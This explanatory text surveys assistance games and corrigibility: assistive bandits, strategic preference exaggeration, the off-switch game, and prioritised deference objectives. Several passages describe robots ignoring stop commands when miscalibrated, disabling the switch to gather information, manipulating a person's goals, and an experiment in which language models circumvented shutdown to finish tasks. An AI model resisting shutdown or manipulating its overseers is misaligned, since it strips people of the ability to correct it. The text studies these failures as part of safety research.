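A person can have all the facts and still not know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* simulates such people. Each has four options, and each option gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option, and the helper provides either that one or another. The person sees the reward, but the helper sees only the requests.

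The people followed five learning strategies. For each strategy, the researchers trained a neural network to help, then tested a helper that wrongly assumed the person already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward over the 50 rounds compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Helper has the right model | Helper assumes the person already knows |
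|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

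A helper that wrongly assumes frequent requests reflect settled preferences can keep people stuck with an early mistake. If someone's first visit to a good café happens to go badly, they may keep asking for their usual one, and the helper will never suggest the good café again.

The second learner benefited most from help, despite using a poor strategy. This learner repeats a request after a reward and switches after no reward, so the helper can work out every reward and use a much better learning strategy itself. With help, the learner scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2-point loss of the best learner working alone. Across strategies, people were easier to help when their requests gave more information about the best option.

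In another version, the helper could choose an option before the person asked for anything. It learned to try all the options first so that the person could find out what each was like, then watch what they chose and stick with the one they seemed to like best. If the helper had always deferred to the person, they would have been exactly as well off as without it.

The study simulated people with short algorithms, and a helper trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm. A designer would need to know how actual users learn before relying on one of these helpers, and the study did not test that.

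*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about someone whose choices improve over time. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best but not how the others compare. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them almost as much, and their choices look the same either way.

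The observer can learn much more if the person keeps choosing among all the options and picks better ones more often. It can then infer the full set of preferences from how often the person picks each option, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks as the person learns. The full set is useful when the favourite becomes unavailable, because a system that knows only someone's first choice has no basis for recommending a second.

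### Several people, one machine

In an assistance game with one user, the user and the machine have the same objective, so the user has no reason to mislead the machine. If there are several users, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

Two housemates share a heating system that will learn from one day of manual control by each. One prefers 18 degrees and the other 22, and the system will then keep the house at the average of the two temperatures they chose. If both choose the temperature they prefer, it settles on 20. But if the first chooses 18 and the second chooses 26, it settles on 22, which is the temperature the second housemate prefers.

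To exaggerate, the second housemate has to spend an uncomfortable day at 26 degrees. Suppose each person's discomfort on a given day is the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal, and the first housemate is honest. If the system will run for only one day, the second does best by choosing 22.8 degrees. If it will run for 30 days, the best choice is about 25.5. If both housemates exaggerate equally, the average stays at 20, and neither gains anything from their uncomfortable day.

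*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to machines that learn from several people. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person decide.

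The theorem allows for every possible set of preferences, so its conclusion may not hold when preferences are restricted. For example, a heating system could choose the middle of the temperatures that three housemates request. If each housemate prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by exaggerating.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to make people experience the immediate consequences of the choices they demonstrate. This leaves fewer situations in which people benefit from misleading the machine. In this version, the machine decides who controls the system next and when to take over.

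Even when people express their preferences honestly, the machine needs a rule for combining them. It could maximise the total reward or protect whoever is worst off, and these rules can lead to different temperatures. The designer or the group should choose the rule, because no individual's behaviour reveals which one to use.

### When deference ends too early

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that the robot decides whether to defer using the same beliefs that may be wrong. Suppose a harmless action is worth 10, a harmful one −20 and a blocked one 0. An action has a 30% chance of being harmful, but a badly specified model puts the chance at 5%. The person deciding whether to allow it errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 7.4, so it acts. At the true 30% chance of harm, acting is worth 1 and waiting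 is worth 4.4.

A wrong model of the person can cause the same failure. If the robot has the right belief about the action but assumes the person errs half the time, it acts without waiting and earns 1. If the person actually errs only 5% of the time, waiting would have earned 6.35.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work as a last resort when other parts of the system have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior and a correct reward function. Carey wants a small, verified module that can override the system's actions and that the system has no incentive to remove, even when much of the system's model is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could still be an assistance game.

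A second objection is that learning removes a robot's doubt, even if it starts with plenty. Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn about people's preferences, it has no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised this objection, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours assistance games.

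In the last row of the table on error rates, a robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good announces its plan, and a person who errs once in a hundred decisions tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action is harmful rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The robot still expects the action to be worth about 7.3, so it will ignore the stop if it can.

If the robot's 99.9% confidence is justified, ten out of eleven such stops are mistakes, and obeying them wastes good actions. But a robot with a bad model can be equally confident, and the person can't tell from the number whether the confidence is justified. Even unlimited observation may not correct the error if the true reward isn't among the candidates, as the Google Maps work showed when the model treated a blocked road as a preference.

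The AI also has to be unsure about the right thing. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

A designer could keep the machine somewhat uncertain by letting the preferences in its model change over time, so that it always has more to learn. This helps with a user who changes their mind, but not with a mistake that the model cannot represent.

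Even a machine that is uncertain about $U$ may not need the person's decision if it can get the information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. In the first example, waiting is worth 5.7 to the robot if the person errs 10% of the time. If the robot could disable the switch, learn $U$ from the person's emails and then decide, that would be worth 7. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the machine can get information, as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

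The machine may also be able to change what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a machine whose first action could be manipulative, such as propaganda or drugging the person. If the person pursues one goal after manipulation and another without it, the machine can choose whichever goal is easier to satisfy. A manipulated person may then approve everything the machine does and never use the off switch. The standard assistance game can't describe this properly because it assumes the person's goal is fixed from the start.

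### Deference as a separate priority

Deference that depends on a machine's calculation can fail when the calculation is wrong, so a designer can make deference a goal of its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

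In a simplified version with only the first and last objectives, the machine scores $+\alpha$ for waiting and $-\alpha$ for acting alone or switching itself off, in addition to its task reward. If the task reward always lies between −20 and +20, it can favor an alternative over waiting by at most 40 points. Setting $\alpha = 21$ favors waiting by 42 points, so the machine waits whatever it believes about the action or the person.

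This removes the failure in the earlier example, where the robot assigned only a 5% probability to harm. The robot now calculates a score of $21 + 7.4 = 28.4$ for waiting and $-21 + 8.5 = -12.5$ for acting, so it waits. But it also waits when the person really is worse at deciding than it is, as when the toddler has the switch.

Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. A machine can defer perfectly while its overseer approves harmful actions, and a machine that resists correction can still be beneficial. Nayebi has to make two assumptions to guarantee a benefit on average: that the overseer stops every action that looks harmful given what the overseer knows, and that switching the machine off does no harm on average.

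Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction priority over the task, and explain why that priority has to depend on what the person says. A machine that always prefers to stay on will try to prevent a shutdown, and one that always prefers to be off will try to cause one. The machine should instead prefer to shut down if the person has asked it to, and to continue if they haven't.

In one version of the assistance game, a machine will stay under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it represents how unsure it is about that person's preferences. Ordinary reward models don't represent this uncertainty. The same work also shows that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look irrational, since they may choose differently next time. A machine trained on such choices would conclude that people err more often than they do, and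 would defer to them less.

Putting deference into the objective brings back the problems of written and learned rewards. Nayebi's guarantees allow for small errors in the learned objectives, but someone still has to train the system until its errors are that small, including in situations where deferring is difficult. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine modified by an attacker will ever stop deferring, although this can be checked over a limited time.

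Rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training may also produce a stable tendency to accept correction, an idea *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano. This is plausible, but instructions alone don't reliably produce such a tendency. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over user messages.

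### Who should hold the switch

The off-switch game gives a designer a good reason to build machines that track their uncertainty about people's preferences, but only a weak reason to rely on that uncertainty to keep the off switch working, because the switch is most valuable when the machine's beliefs are badly wrong. A designer can use separate mechanisms, so that a robot uses its beliefs to decide when to question an order to cross the flower bed, while a stop command takes effect whatever the robot believes.

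This division has few drawbacks when stopping by mistake does little harm. A delivery robot that halts by mistake delivers a parcel late, and someone can restart it. But following a mistaken order of the ordinary kind can do damage that the robot could have predicted, so the robot can reasonably object, explain what it knows, and ask the person to confirm. The person then learns any fact they were missing, or the robot learns that they have changed their mind and its evidence is out of date.

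The designer also has to decide who can press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the toddler to show that a machine should sometimes prefer its own judgement, but the car doesn't have to make that decision if its designer gives the switch to a parent or a remote operator instead. The designer also has to define "off", because a car that stops dead in a motorway lane is more dangerous than one that pulls over first.
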